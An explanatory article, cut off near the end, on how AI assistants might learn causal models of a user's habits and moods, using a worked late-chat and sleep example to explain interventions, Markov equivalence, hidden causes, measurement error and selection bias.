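# How reliable are the causal models AI systems learn about the people they assist?

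## Causal graphs and why an assistant would want one of its user

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. Each point stands for a variable, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would directly change B. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science use these graphs to predict what an action will do. An AI assistant that advises one person over months has to make such predictions about that person's habits, moods and relationships. It can start from an assumed graph or infer one from data, which is called causal discovery.

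Suppose an assistant has a record of 1,000 nights with one user. The user chats late with the assistant on 400 of them and has trouble sleeping on 360. Both happen on 240.

| | Trouble sleeping | No trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late chat | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| No late chat | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Trouble sleeping occurs on 60% of the nights with late chat and on 20% of the nights without. If late chat keeps the user awake, the assistant should stop chatting late. But people who cannot sleep often reach for their phones, and in that case the arrow runs from trouble sleeping to late chat. The record holds one yes or no per variable per night, so it does not show which came first.

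### Seeing and intervening

Let L stand for late chat and T for trouble sleeping. In the table, 20% of the nights that happened to pass without late chat were bad, so P(T | L = no) is 20%. The assistant instead needs to know what share of nights would be bad if it refused to chat late. Refusing sets L from outside, which is called an intervention and written do(L = no). The probability of a bad night would then be P(T | do(L = no)), which depends on the graph.

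*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the standard rule for computing the effect of an intervention. In a causal graph with no loops, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. An intervention that sets a variable removes that variable's factor from the product and leaves the others unchanged.

- If L → T, the factors are P(L) and P(T | L). Setting L to "no" deletes P(L) and leaves P(T | L = no), which is 20%. Bad nights fall from 360 to 200 in 1,000.
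- If T → L, the factors are P(T) and P(L | T). Setting L to "no" deletes P(L | T) and leaves P(T), which is 36%. The user still has 360 bad nights, and on 240 of them has lost someone to talk to.

Both graphs reproduce the table exactly, since 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.36 × 2/3 both equal 0.24. Data from more nights of the same kind would therefore not help distinguish them.

### Chains, forks and colliders

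A third explanation has no arrow between L and T. Suppose half of the 1,000 days were stressful. After the 500 stressful days, the user chats late on 350 nights and sleeps badly 68% of the time, whether there was a late chat (238 of 350 nights) or not (102 of 150). After the 500 calm days, the user chats late on 50 nights and sleeps badly 4% of the time, again with a late chat (2 of 50) or without one (18 of 450). Together, these nights give the original table, but the assistant's refusing to chat would not change the user's sleep.

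This arrangement, late chat ← stress → trouble sleeping, is a fork. Once the assistant knows how stressed the user was that day, knowing whether they chatted late doesn't help it predict trouble sleeping. In other words, late chat and trouble sleeping are conditionally independent given stress.

In a chain, the arrows all point the same way, as in late chat → trouble sleeping → tiredness the next morning. Here too, the middle variable screens off the two ends from each other. If the assistant knows that the user slept badly, it learns nothing more about tiredness from the late chat.

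In a collider, two arrows point to the same variable, as in trouble sleeping → tiredness ← early alarm. Bad nights and early alarms may be unrelated, but they become correlated when the assistant looks only at tired mornings. If those are the only two causes of tiredness, a tired user whose alarm was not early must have slept badly. An assistant that hears about sleep mainly when the user complains of being tired has data selected in this way, so it can infer a causal link between bad nights and early alarms that does not exist.

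These patterns are what most discovery methods work from. They have limits, because chains and forks leave the same independences behind (graphs that agree on all of them form a Markov equivalence class). To get from independences in data to arrows, the methods usually rely on four assumptions:

- **Markov condition:** given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that it does not itself affect.
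- **Faithfulness:** every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph, and none from effects that cancel.
- **No hidden common cause:** the data include every variable that affects two of the others.
- **No cycles:** no chain of arrows returns to its start, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

These assumptions may not hold in everyday life. A late chat might delay bedtime but also calm the user down, and if the two effects cancelled out, the data would show chats and sleep as independent even though the graph connects them with arrows. The assistant may also have no record of which days were stressful. And a bad night may lead to a late chat the next evening, and then to another bad night. This is a cycle if the graph has a single point for each variable, but not if it has separate points for each day.

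### How causal beliefs get into an assistant

Engineers can run a discovery algorithm on the user's records to produce an explicit graph, which they or the user can read and dispute arrow by arrow.

A language model can also supply the judgement in words. If it is given the user's history and asked about the late chats, it may write that the user is probably stressed at work, and the assistant then acts on that sentence. The model draws on text about people in general and on the information it has about this user. The procedure doesn't require it to check its answer against the 1,000 nights.

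Finally, a trained network may contain causal structure implicitly, even if nobody designed it to. Richens and Everitt proved that under certain conditions it must. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score, the utility. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible policy's. The environment then shifts through local interventions, which fix a variable at one value, change its values by a rule that ignores all other variables, or choose among such changes at random. If the agent's regret stays below some bound δ under all these shifts, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the utility. While δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it. At zero regret the model is exact, and at higher regret some weak arrows may be missing.

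The late-chat case shows how an assistant's decisions can reveal the direction of a causal arrow. Suppose the assistant predicts each evening whether the user will have trouble sleeping, and scores one point if it is right. It is then told that somebody will make the user chat late every night. If late chats cause trouble sleeping (L → T), the user will sleep badly on 60% of those nights, so "trouble" is the better prediction. If trouble sleeping causes late chats (T → L), the figure is only 36%, so "no trouble" is better. To choose the better prediction in both cases, the assistant has to distinguish them.

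An observer can recover the probabilities by mixing interventions. With probability q, somebody makes the user chat late, and otherwise they guarantee a good night. If L → T, the chance of trouble is 0.6q, so the best prediction switches from no trouble to trouble at q = 5/6. An observer who sees the switch there can divide 0.5 by 5/6 to recover the 60%. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a similar case, where a switch at 5/7 gives a probability of 7/10. The full proof repeats this step for causes further and further upstream. The *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition that robust control of the utility requires knowing how its causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on.

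How much this implies about a real assistant depends on the conditions:

- The agent must do well under local interventions on every variable in the environment, and under all mixtures of them. Accuracy on ordinary nights is no evidence of that, because a predictor that knows only the table does equally well whichever way the arrow points.
- The agent receives a description of the shift. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, since adapting to an unannounced shift is harder and needs at least the same knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the proof reads the model off by varying this input, which an agent that sees only its own history does not have.
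- The best decision must change under at least some shifts. Otherwise one fixed habit would do.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions have finely tuned numbers, for instance a variable that alters the spread of an outcome and leaves its average alone.
- The decision must not affect the variables that feed the utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this as a setting with no chain of consequences to reason through.

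The last condition excludes most of what an assistant does, since its advice is supposed to change the user's evening. Richens and Everitt expected that the condition could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The algorithm in their shorter paper still takes as given which variables the decision directly affects, and it does not return the probabilities for those variables. For an assistant, those variables would include the user's immediate reactions to it.

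*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), however, proves a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging, fully observed environment. If such an agent can handle goals with several steps, it must have learned to predict what its actions lead to. But it need not know which way an arrow points between two variables that change in the same time step, such as late chat and trouble sleeping when both are recorded as nightly totals. An assistant could therefore be very good at a wide range of tasks for this user and still be unable to answer the question about late chat.

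Richens and Everitt checked their result on 1,000 simulated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. Applying it to a commercial assistant would require first showing that the assistant has low regret under a wide range of changes to a person's life, which is much harder. Even then, the theorem would establish only that the assistant's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a causal model. As Richens and colleagues say of their own theorem, this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

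### What current assistants store

The public documents of 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that assistants judge causes in words. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Google's Personal Intelligence searches a user's email, photos and other data for relevant pieces and puts them into the working context of the Gemini model, which then reasons over them. It acknowledges that Gemini may suggest more concerts based on a receipt for heavy metal tickets, when the user bought the tickets as a present for a brother. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives a similar example, in which Gemini may infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user goes there out of love for a son. In both cases the pattern in the data is real, but the inferred cause is wrong. Woodward's remedy is for the user to correct Gemini,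 although Venkatachary concedes that it sometimes overlooks corrections.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe memories made of text. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that goes through many of a user's ChatGPT conversations and writes up what it finds, with a summary the user can read and edit. OpenAI tests whether the memory carries facts forward, follows stated preferences and stays up to date. A memory could pass these tests and still contain the wrong reason for a habit. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, which the user can open, change or delete. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates that design to August 25, 2026.

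None of these companies mentions a causal graph or a discovery algorithm in these product descriptions, but a company may well run components that it does not describe there.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalized assistant that speaks up unprompted and has to learn when that is welcome. It represents each user as a vector of weights on five dimensions: scheduling, priorities among tasks, how much the assistant may do alone, communication style, and adaptation to context. A small language model first learns the general pattern from about 100,000 simulated examples. On the user's device, it then keeps a direction and a strength for each dimension. The direction is the model's average internal activity on the user's written comments about how the assistant should behave, minus its average on responses the user rejected or ignored. The strength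 rises with complaints and fades without them. Whenever the assistant writes, it adds the weighted directions to its internal activity.

The method works well for its purpose. On simulated users, the share of moments when the assistant correctly chose to speak or stay silent rose from 14% to 82% with the general training alone. But the stored state consists of weights, with no arrows between variables, so although it can record that a user dislikes suggestions after eleven at night, it can't be used to work out whether the user would sleep better without them.

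### The proposal to learn a causal model of preferences

In the early 2020s, a physicist finishing a doctorate on quantum algorithms proposed giving an assistant an explicit causal model of what its user wants. The physicist described the idea in grant applications to the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, and later in a contest entry on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. Open Philanthropy accepted its application, but the physicist postponed the project.

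The proposal relied on causal representation learning, a family of methods that try to find the variables in raw data such as images or text, along with the arrows between them. The main expected benefit was robustness. A system that learns preferences from behavior, for example through a reward model (a model trained on people's choices or ratings to predict what they will prefer), may learn to track something that merely accompanies what people care about. A causal model should keep the two apart when circumstances change, including when the AI changes them. Other hoped-for benefits were that people could inspect and correct the model, that it would need less feedback, and that it would show whether an assistant had an incentive to manipulate the preferences it was meant to serve. The system could also ask for demonstrations in situations designed to separate two motives that usually occur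 together. The work was to start in simple simulated worlds and Atari games, then move on to language.

The author acknowledged several limitations. Causal inference takes a lot of computation, its methods trailed ordinary machine learning on standard tasks, and discovering a graph is hard even when the variables are supplied. Observation alone is generally not enough to recover the graph. The nodes of a learned graph are unlabeled, so somebody has to interpret them, and a single preference may be spread across several nodes. Knowing what people want also does not make a system pursue it. The author also assumed that causal models can approximate how people think, and called this a relatively large assumption worth testing.

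A specialist in causal inference raised sharper objections in a comment on the Open Philanthropy application, arguing that the term "causal representation learning" covered too many unrelated problems and that people in machine learning kept reinventing classical causal inference, often badly. The author accepted the first point, narrowed the term to learning causal variables and using them in reinforcement learning, and admitted still having much of the classical literature to read.

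The more important disagreement was over what makes a problem causal. The critic held that a problem is causal when there is a gap between the distribution one wants to know about and the smaller one that the data cover. Classical prediction and many other problems that look causal have no such gap, but adapting to a new domain does. The late-chat question fits this definition well, because the assistant has data on nights when the user chose whether to chat, but the question is about nights under a rule against chatting late. The author answered that learning values may be causal too, because nobody observes preferences directly and they can act as a hidden common cause of what people do.

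The author had also argued that causal models would help when an AI changes the world in ways nobody foresaw. The critic replied that no statistical tool can predict something without data on it. The author agreed and turned to transportability, the study of when a causal finding from a setting where someone has intervened also holds in a setting where there are only observations. For the user who chats late, this would require records of nights when someone deliberately allowed or prevented the chat, either for this user or for people who are similar enough.

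## Choosing what to measure about a person

Before any algorithm runs, someone has to decide what each variable represents, whose days to record, how often to take measurements, and which records to keep. A poor choice can put a false arrow in the causal graph, and collecting more data of the same kind will not remove it.

### Answers in place of moods

An assistant cannot record stress itself, only a user's answer to a question about stress, or clicks and messages that tend to go with it. In the earlier example where stress caused both late chats and trouble sleeping, the two became independent once the assistant knew how stressful the day had been. Suppose that it asks "Was today stressful?" and the user gives the wrong answer on one day in five, at random. The user then says yes on 400 of the 500 stressful days and on 100 of the 500 calm ones. The nights after a "yes" look like this:

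| | Nights | With trouble sleeping | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late chat | 290 | 191 | 66% |
| No late chat | 210 | 85 | 40% |

Late chats have no effect on sleep in this example, but a gap of about 25 points remains among days with the same answer about stress. An algorithm that tests for conditional independence would link late chats to trouble sleeping, and data from more nights would only strengthen the evidence for this mistaken link. If the user answers two questions about stress and makes independent mistakes on them, the gap falls to about 10 points on days when both answers are yes. A link that keeps shrinking as measurement improves may be due entirely to poor measurement.

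With enough questions, an algorithm can try to infer the hidden variable itself. The Big Five questionnaire, for example, measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism with ten statements for each trait, such as "I get stressed out easily", which people rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). In *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyzed close to 20,000 sets of answers from an online version of the questionnaire.

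Their method looks for hidden variables in the covariances, which measure how strongly two answers rise and fall together. Suppose a single trait with a variance of 1 drives four answers with strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and nothing else connects the answers. The covariance of any two answers is then the product of their strengths. Multiplying the covariance of answers 1 and 3 by that of answers 2 and 4 gives 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024, and pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 gives the same result, 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024. Direct arrows between the answers would usually break this equality. The method searches for this pattern and larger versions of it (in matrix terms, blocks of covariances with low rank), and adds hidden nodes where the visible variables cannot explain the pattern. It assumes linear effects and no cycles. It also needs several measured effects of each hidden variable, so an assistant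 that asks one mood question a day cannot use it to find a mood node.

Dong and colleagues found hidden nodes that clearly matched conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion, and another that they linked more loosely to openness. They found none for neuroticism. The answer to "I often feel blue" had an arrow to "I have frequent mood swings", which had an arrow to "I change my mood a lot". They suggest that the first statement may be so well designed that it captures neuroticism completely. Their graph also has an arrow from having difficulty with abstract ideas to not being interested in them, and another from having a rich vocabulary to using difficult words. But the statements in each pair overlap in meaning, which could make the answers correlate without either causing the other.

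Other analyses of Big Five data from the same website do find neuroticism:

- *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025) used only the first five statements for each trait, which leaves out "I often feel blue". Its model allows hidden nodes to cause answers but does not allow answers to cause each other. It found a neuroticism node, and gave "I feel comfortable around people" three hidden causes: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
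- *The generalized lower triangular process prior* (2026) found strong support for five hidden dimensions.
- *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) fitted a model with five traits, which matched the intended groups of statements with modest overlap.

The missing node is weak evidence about whether neuroticism exists, because which hidden nodes appear depends partly on the statements included and the arrows the model allows.

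Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, where they argue that language models should not supply arrows. They note that a hidden node may match a known trait, mix several groups of questions, reflect a style of answering or arise from the method's assumptions. A style of answering is sometimes easy to spot. Someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot", so a node that raises agreement with both is unlikely to be extraversion.

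The algorithm also returns hidden nodes without names. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, treat naming as a separate step. Their system locates an unnamed variable in the graph relative to named ones, and a language model then uses that position to name it with a phrase. They also show how naming from general knowledge can go wrong. Given unlabeled recordings from a car, an earlier method called forward acceleration "pitch rate" and gave another unnamed channel the same name. An assistant could similarly label a node "anxiety" because anxiety is common, even when nothing in the user's data supports that label.

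### One graph for everyone, or one for each person

Each person in the Big Five data answered once, so the resulting graph describes differences between people. An assistant usually needs to know what changes within one person, and a correlation within one person can have the opposite sign from the correlation across people. Suppose three users chat with the assistant for different lengths of time on three evenings, then rate their stress from 0 to 10 at bedtime.

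| | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0 min, stress 3 | 10 min, stress 2 | 20 min, stress 1 | 10 min, stress 2 |
| User B | 20 min, stress 6 | 30 min, stress 5 | 40 min, stress 4 | 30 min, stress 5 |
| User C | 40 min, stress 9 | 50 min, stress 8 | 60 min, stress 7 | 50 min, stress 8 |

Each user's stress is one point lower for every ten more minutes of chat. But users who chat more on average are also more stressed on average, so when all nine evenings are pooled, the best-fitting line shows stress rising by one point for every ten minutes. The correlation is −1 for each user and +0.71 in the pooled data. An assistant that relied on the pooled data would shorten its chats with user B to reduce B's stress, but this would increase it if the pattern within each user is causal.

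Subtracting each user's averages before pooling reveals the negative relationship. But the result is still an average over users, and some may differ from it.

In real data too, a pattern found across a group may not hold for each person in it. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues on six samples, in which the variance was up to four times larger in individuals than in groups. Fear and avoidance were always positively correlated across people, but the results within people varied: one subgroup showed no correlation, and a few individuals showed a negative one, meaning that they were more likely to approach a situation when afraid. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* reports that people with mood disorders have higher cortisol on average, but that a study of 30 individuals over time found that the link between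 mood and cortisol differed greatly from one person to the next. Group results apply to individuals only under a condition called ergodicity, which roughly means that the statistics across people match the statistics over time within each person.

One alternative is to fit a separate causal graph for each person. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) reports that psychologists have so far mostly used causal discovery to study groups. But one study it cites fitted graphs for three patients with eating disorders and found a different causal pathway to symptoms in each.

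In *Complex Dynamics in Psychological Data*, Vitanza, De Lellis and colleagues (2025) studied 45 people with generalized anxiety disorder (23), major depression (11) or both (11). Participants used a phone to rate 22 moods and symptoms from 0 to 100, four times a day for about 30 days. They completed 113 surveys each on average.

The researchers ran the PCMCI+ algorithm on each participant's record. For each symptom, it first identifies which symptoms in the previous survey might affect it. It then retests each possible link while holding other likely causes of both symptoms fixed, and tests links within the same survey in a similar way. Links between surveys point forward in time, but links within a survey get a direction only where colliders and related rules determine one. The independence test they chose can detect curved as well as straight-line relationships.

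They report that the graphs varied substantially even among people with the same diagnosis. But they compared only the number of links each symptom had, ignoring which symptom it was, so a graph in which worry leads to fatigue could match one in which anger leads to procrastination. The result describes the overall shape of the graphs and doesn't show how many links two patients share.

The study also doesn't establish how much of the variation is real. With 22 symptoms there are 715 possible links (484 from one survey to the next, including each symptom's link to itself, and 231 within a survey), and only about 113 surveys per person to test them. Vitanza and colleagues checked the algorithm on simulated data of similar length, and it found one linear and two nonlinear effects, while older methods found only the linear one. But those simulations had just three variables. The patients' true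 causal graphs were not known, so the results could not be compared with them, and nobody changed one symptom to see whether another changed in response. PCMCI+ also assumes no hidden common causes and causal relationships that stay the same all month.

The researchers then added up the graphs within each diagnosis. The combined anxiety graph was more densely connected than the others, which they relate to the constant worry and arousal of anxiety. But it combines 23 people's graphs, while each of the others combines only 11, and the researchers describe no adjustment for this. Their main result, 91% accuracy in telling anxiety from depression, comes from a separate classifier that used measures of how irregular each person's ratings were, so it doesn't validate the graphs either.

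A useful check would be to split each person's month of data in half and fit a graph to each half. If the two graphs from one person differ as much as graphs from two different people, the individual graphs are mostly noise. An assistant with a year of data on one user could run this check, though differences between the halves could also reflect changes in the user's life.

### Loops and the time between records

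Mood and sleep affect each other. Suppose raising a user's evening mood by one unit improves that night's sleep quality by 0.5 units, and raising sleep quality by one unit improves the next evening's mood by 0.5 units. If both have a variance of 1, sleep quality has a correlation of 0.5 with mood on both the evening before and the evening after.

Now suppose the assistant stores one row a day, with one number for mood and one for sleep. A sleep tracker may file the night from Monday to Tuesday under either date. If it uses Monday, the row pairs that night's sleep with Monday's mood, which influenced it, and if it uses Tuesday, the row pairs the sleep with Tuesday's mood, which the sleep influenced. The correlation within rows is 0.5 in both cases.

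An algorithm that treats each row as a separate case and forbids cycles can draw only one of the two arrows between sleep and mood. If it draws sleep → mood, the graph implies that improving the user's mood will not affect their sleep. In fact, raising Monday's mood by one unit would improve Monday night's sleep by 0.5, Tuesday's mood by 0.25 and Tuesday night's sleep by 0.125.

Most methods for data without a time order also rule out cycles, although Zhu and colleagues point to some algorithms that allow them. The absence of cycles from a published graph is therefore not evidence that there are none. Dong and colleagues, for instance, wrote their program to block any step that would create a cycle, because tests on limited data can contradict each other.

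Giving each day its own variables removes the loop between mood and sleep. Monday's mood → Monday night's sleep → Tuesday's mood is an ordinary chain, which the algorithm can recover if the assistant knows when each value was recorded. To see whether a loop is likely, an analyst can shift the sleep column by one day and compare how closely sleep is related to the mood before it and the mood after it. If the two relationships are about equally strong, a single arrow between mood and sleep is probably not enough.

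The interval between measurements also matters. If the assistant asks about mood only on Sundays, the correlation between one Sunday's mood and the next is 0.25 to the seventh power, or about 0.00006. Mood and that night's sleep still have a correlation of 0.5, but the day-to-day effects that would reveal the loop between mood and sleep have faded by the next Sunday. *Tobacco smoking and depression* similarly criticizes medical studies that take a few measurements at long intervals, because they miss changes within a person and their standard methods cannot account for feedback.

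Frequent records can still be unevenly spaced. When a survey runs four times a day, the surveys are a few hours apart during the day, but the overnight gap is much longer. If a causal model treats each gap as one step, an arrow from one survey to the next mixes effects that take different amounts of time.

### What the assistant offers, and who stays

An assistant also influences the data it learns from. If it suggests breathing exercises only on bad nights, the exercises will be associated with poor sleep in its log, even if they help. If it never suggests calling a friend, the log may contain almost nothing about what such a call would do. The log needs to include what the assistant offered and why, as well as what the user chose.

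Users who leave cause another problem. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, 40% are lonely, 30% have insomnia, and the two conditions are unrelated. Everyone with at least one of these conditions keeps using the assistant at night. Of the 420 people with neither, only 42 stay.

| | Insomnia | No insomnia | Share with insomnia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, at sign-up | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| Not lonely, at sign-up | 180 | 420 | 30% |
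| Lonely, stayed | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| Not lonely, stayed | 180 | 42 | 81% |

Among the 622 people who stay, loneliness seems to protect against insomnia. This correlation appears because both problems cause people to stay, which makes staying a collider, and the log contains only people who stayed. An assistant that mistook the correlation for an effect might worry that helping a lonely user make friends would worsen their sleep. The company can detect the error if it asked everyone about both problems at sign-up, because the two are uncorrelated in those answers.

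Selecting which cases to study can make unrelated variables look as if they reflect a hidden trait. In *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) start with four unrelated variables and keep only the cases where a weighted sum of them falls within a certain range. In the remaining cases, the covariances satisfy the same equality as those of four variables with one hidden cause. With only four variables, this kind of covariance pattern can't distinguish selection from a hidden cause, but with more variables it sometimes can.

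Dai and colleagues then looked for selection in the Big Five data, taking the five traits as given. They found signs that agreeableness affected who was in the data, and suggested that more agreeable people may be more willing to respond. This is plausible, since the data came from people who chose to take an online test, finished it and agreed to share their answers. They found similar signs for trust in other people in the Canadian, Chinese and German data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. These findings rest on patterns among the people who answered, and they had no data on those who did not.

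### What to write down first

Zheng and colleagues point out that handling missing answers, rescaling, recoding and dropping variables can all change the graph, and that lowering a threshold can make a hidden variable appear. They want such steps to be visible decisions by the user. Before running an algorithm on data about a person, it is worth writing down:

- the exact question, click or sensor reading behind each variable, and what else in the data measures the same thing
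- every change made to the raw data, and the thresholds chosen for the algorithm
- how many people the data cover, how many records each person supplies, and whether the graph is supposed to describe a group or one user
- when each value was recorded, what period it covers, and which variables might affect each other in both directions
- what the assistant offered each time, what it could have offered instead, and how it chose
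- who signed up, who left, and what is known about the people who left
- likely common causes that nobody measured

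## Which arrows the data can settle

Even if an assistant chooses its variables well and records them without error, some arrows can stay undecided no matter how long it keeps records. The 1,000 nights of late chats and trouble sleeping are the simplest example.

### Why one table fits both arrows

Either arrow gave the right number of nights with both a late chat and trouble sleeping, and the right numbers for the other three cells. In each product below, the first number is how often the supposed cause was present (or absent), and the second is the share of those nights that also fit the rest of the row.

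| | Chat causes trouble sleeping | Trouble sleeping causes chat | Nights in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late chat, trouble sleeping | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.36 × 2/3 | 240 |
| Late chat, no trouble | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.64 × 1/4 | 160 |
| No late chat, trouble sleeping | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.36 × 1/3 | 120 |
| No late chat, no trouble | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.64 × 3/4 | 480 |

The same thing happens with any other table. P(L) × P(T | L) and P(T) × P(L | T) are two ways of writing the same joint probability, so either graph can match every cell. Comparing how probable each graph makes the data will therefore always give a tie.

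A hidden common cause can also match any table. The hidden variable can have four states, one for each cell, with each state determining both whether the user chats late and whether they sleep badly. If the states occur on 24%, 16%, 12% and 48% of nights, they reproduce the table. Stressful days were a more natural example of such a cause.

### Equivalent graphs

More variables can break the tie. Suppose the assistant also records tiredness the next morning. It finds that all three variables are related, but that late chat and tiredness are independent once it knows how the user slept. Three graphs imply exactly this:

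- late chat → trouble sleeping → tiredness
- late chat ← trouble sleeping → tiredness
- late chat ← trouble sleeping ← tiredness

Data on a person's late chats, sleep and tiredness can fit three causal models equally well: late chat → trouble sleeping → tiredness, late chat ← trouble sleeping → tiredness, and late chat ← trouble sleeping ← tiredness. These models form a Markov equivalence class because they all imply that chats and tiredness are related overall but unrelated among nights with the same quality of sleep. The assistant can rule out the last model because the tiredness came after the night, but the other two differ on whether late chats cause trouble sleeping or result from it. A collider, late chat → trouble sleeping ← tiredness, would produce the opposite pattern, with chats and tiredness related only among nights with the same quality of sleep.

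Verma and Pearl found in 1990 that two DAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders (as stated in Spirtes and Zhang, 2014, *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*). A collider is unshielded if no arrow joins its two causes. If an arrow joins them, they are dependent whatever the assistant holds fixed, so no independence between them can reveal the collider.

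By this rule, the 25 possible DAGs on three variables fall into 11 classes:

- With no arrows, there is one graph, alone in its class.
- With one arrow, there are three classes of two graphs each.
- With two arrows, there are three classes of three graphs, like the one above, and three colliders that are each alone in their class.
- With three arrows, all six graphs belong to one class.

A CPDAG shows a class of graphs in one drawing. An edge has an arrowhead if it points the same way in every graph in the class, and is a plain line if its direction varies. The CPDAG for the three graphs above is late chat — trouble sleeping — tiredness, with no arrowheads.

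Many programs still return a single graph. Ni, Chen and Wang (2025) warn in *Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires via a Bootstrapped Ordinal Bayesian Network* that this graph is generally an arbitrary pick from its equivalence class.

To tell whether late chats cause trouble sleeping or the reverse, the assistant needs another cause of trouble sleeping that is otherwise unrelated to chatting. Suppose traffic makes half the nights noisy, and the user sleeps badly on 48% of noisy nights and 24% of quiet ones. If trouble sleeping causes late chats, the user will chat late on 45% of noisy nights and 35% of quiet ones. If late chats cause trouble sleeping, the share will be 40% on both. A ten-point gap is large enough to show up in 1,000 nights.

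If there is no gap, the graph contains the collider noise → trouble sleeping ← late chat. The arrow must then run from trouble sleeping to tiredness, because reversing it would create another collider, in which noise and tiredness would be unrelated. Neither inference holds if noise also directly causes the user to chat late, because a direct link between noise and late chat shields the collider.

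### How large the classes are

Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted every class for up to ten variables. There are 8,782 classes for five variables and about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> for ten. With ten variables, the average class contains 3.7 DAGs, and 27.5% of classes contain only one. Those DAGs are only about 7% of the total, so a DAG picked at random will usually share its class with others. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, proved that the expected size of a random DAG's class stays below a fixed bound regardless of the number of variables.

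This result counts every DAG as equally likely, and most DAGs have many arrows. In the median class on ten variables, arrows join 25 of the 45 pairs. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the result does not carry over to sparse graphs. If each variable has only a few neighbors on average, the expected class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

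Their proof uses the fact that an arrow can be reversed without leaving its equivalence class exactly when the variables at its two ends have the same other causes. Late chat → trouble sleeping is such an arrow if the graph contains no other cause of either. Sparse graphs have many separate pairs like this, and each pair doubles the number of equivalent graphs, so ten pairs give at least 1,024. The theorem is about very large graphs, and Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of small ones, but the doubling happens at any size. A record of one person's life may well contain several variables whose causes nobody measured.

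### When a common cause may be missing

The traffic noise could show the arrow's direction only on the assumption that the assistant had recorded every common cause. If unrecorded stress causes both late chats and trouble sleeping, noise and late chats will also be unrelated. Finding them unrelated therefore rules out that trouble sleeping causes late chats, but doesn't show that late chats cause trouble sleeping.

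A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, can express this. It represents all the graphs that fit the independences when there may be hidden common causes, and procedures such as FCI produce one from data. Leaving aside selection of the kind that occurs when some users quit, its lines have three kinds of marks at their ends:

- An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end.
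- A tail means that it does, either directly or through other variables.
- A circle means that some of the graphs that fit would have an arrowhead there and others a tail.

The graph would show late chat ∘→ trouble sleeping. Arrowheads at both ends would mean that neither variable causes the other and that a hidden common cause explains why they are related.

A PAG can still settle some arrows. Suppose noise is related to morning tiredness, but not once the assistant knows how the user slept. If a hidden illness caused both trouble sleeping and tiredness, trouble sleeping would be a collider between noise and illness. Among bad nights, the quiet ones would more often be due to illness, so noise would still be related to tiredness once the assistant knew how the user slept. It is not, so if faithfulness holds, trouble sleeping causes tiredness and no hidden variable affects both.

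If there is such an illness, even the skeleton becomes uncertain. Noise is then related to tiredness whatever the assistant holds fixed, so the data cannot show whether noise also tires the user directly. A PAG joins them in either case, so a line in a PAG is not evidence of a direct effect. Jahn and colleagues proved that most arrows in large random graphs with hidden common causes are undecidable in this way. They also proved that reversing a causal loop through three or more variables leaves the independences unchanged, as long as the arrows entering the loop move along by one variable.

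### Effects that cancel

Everything so far depends on faithfulness, which fails when effects cancel out. Suppose an assistant sends its user reminders. Each extra reminder per day directly increases the number of tasks the user completes by 0.30. But it also raises the user's annoyance by 0.6 points, and each point of annoyance reduces the number of completed tasks by 0.5. The total effect is 0.30 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0, so the data show no relationship between reminders and completed tasks.

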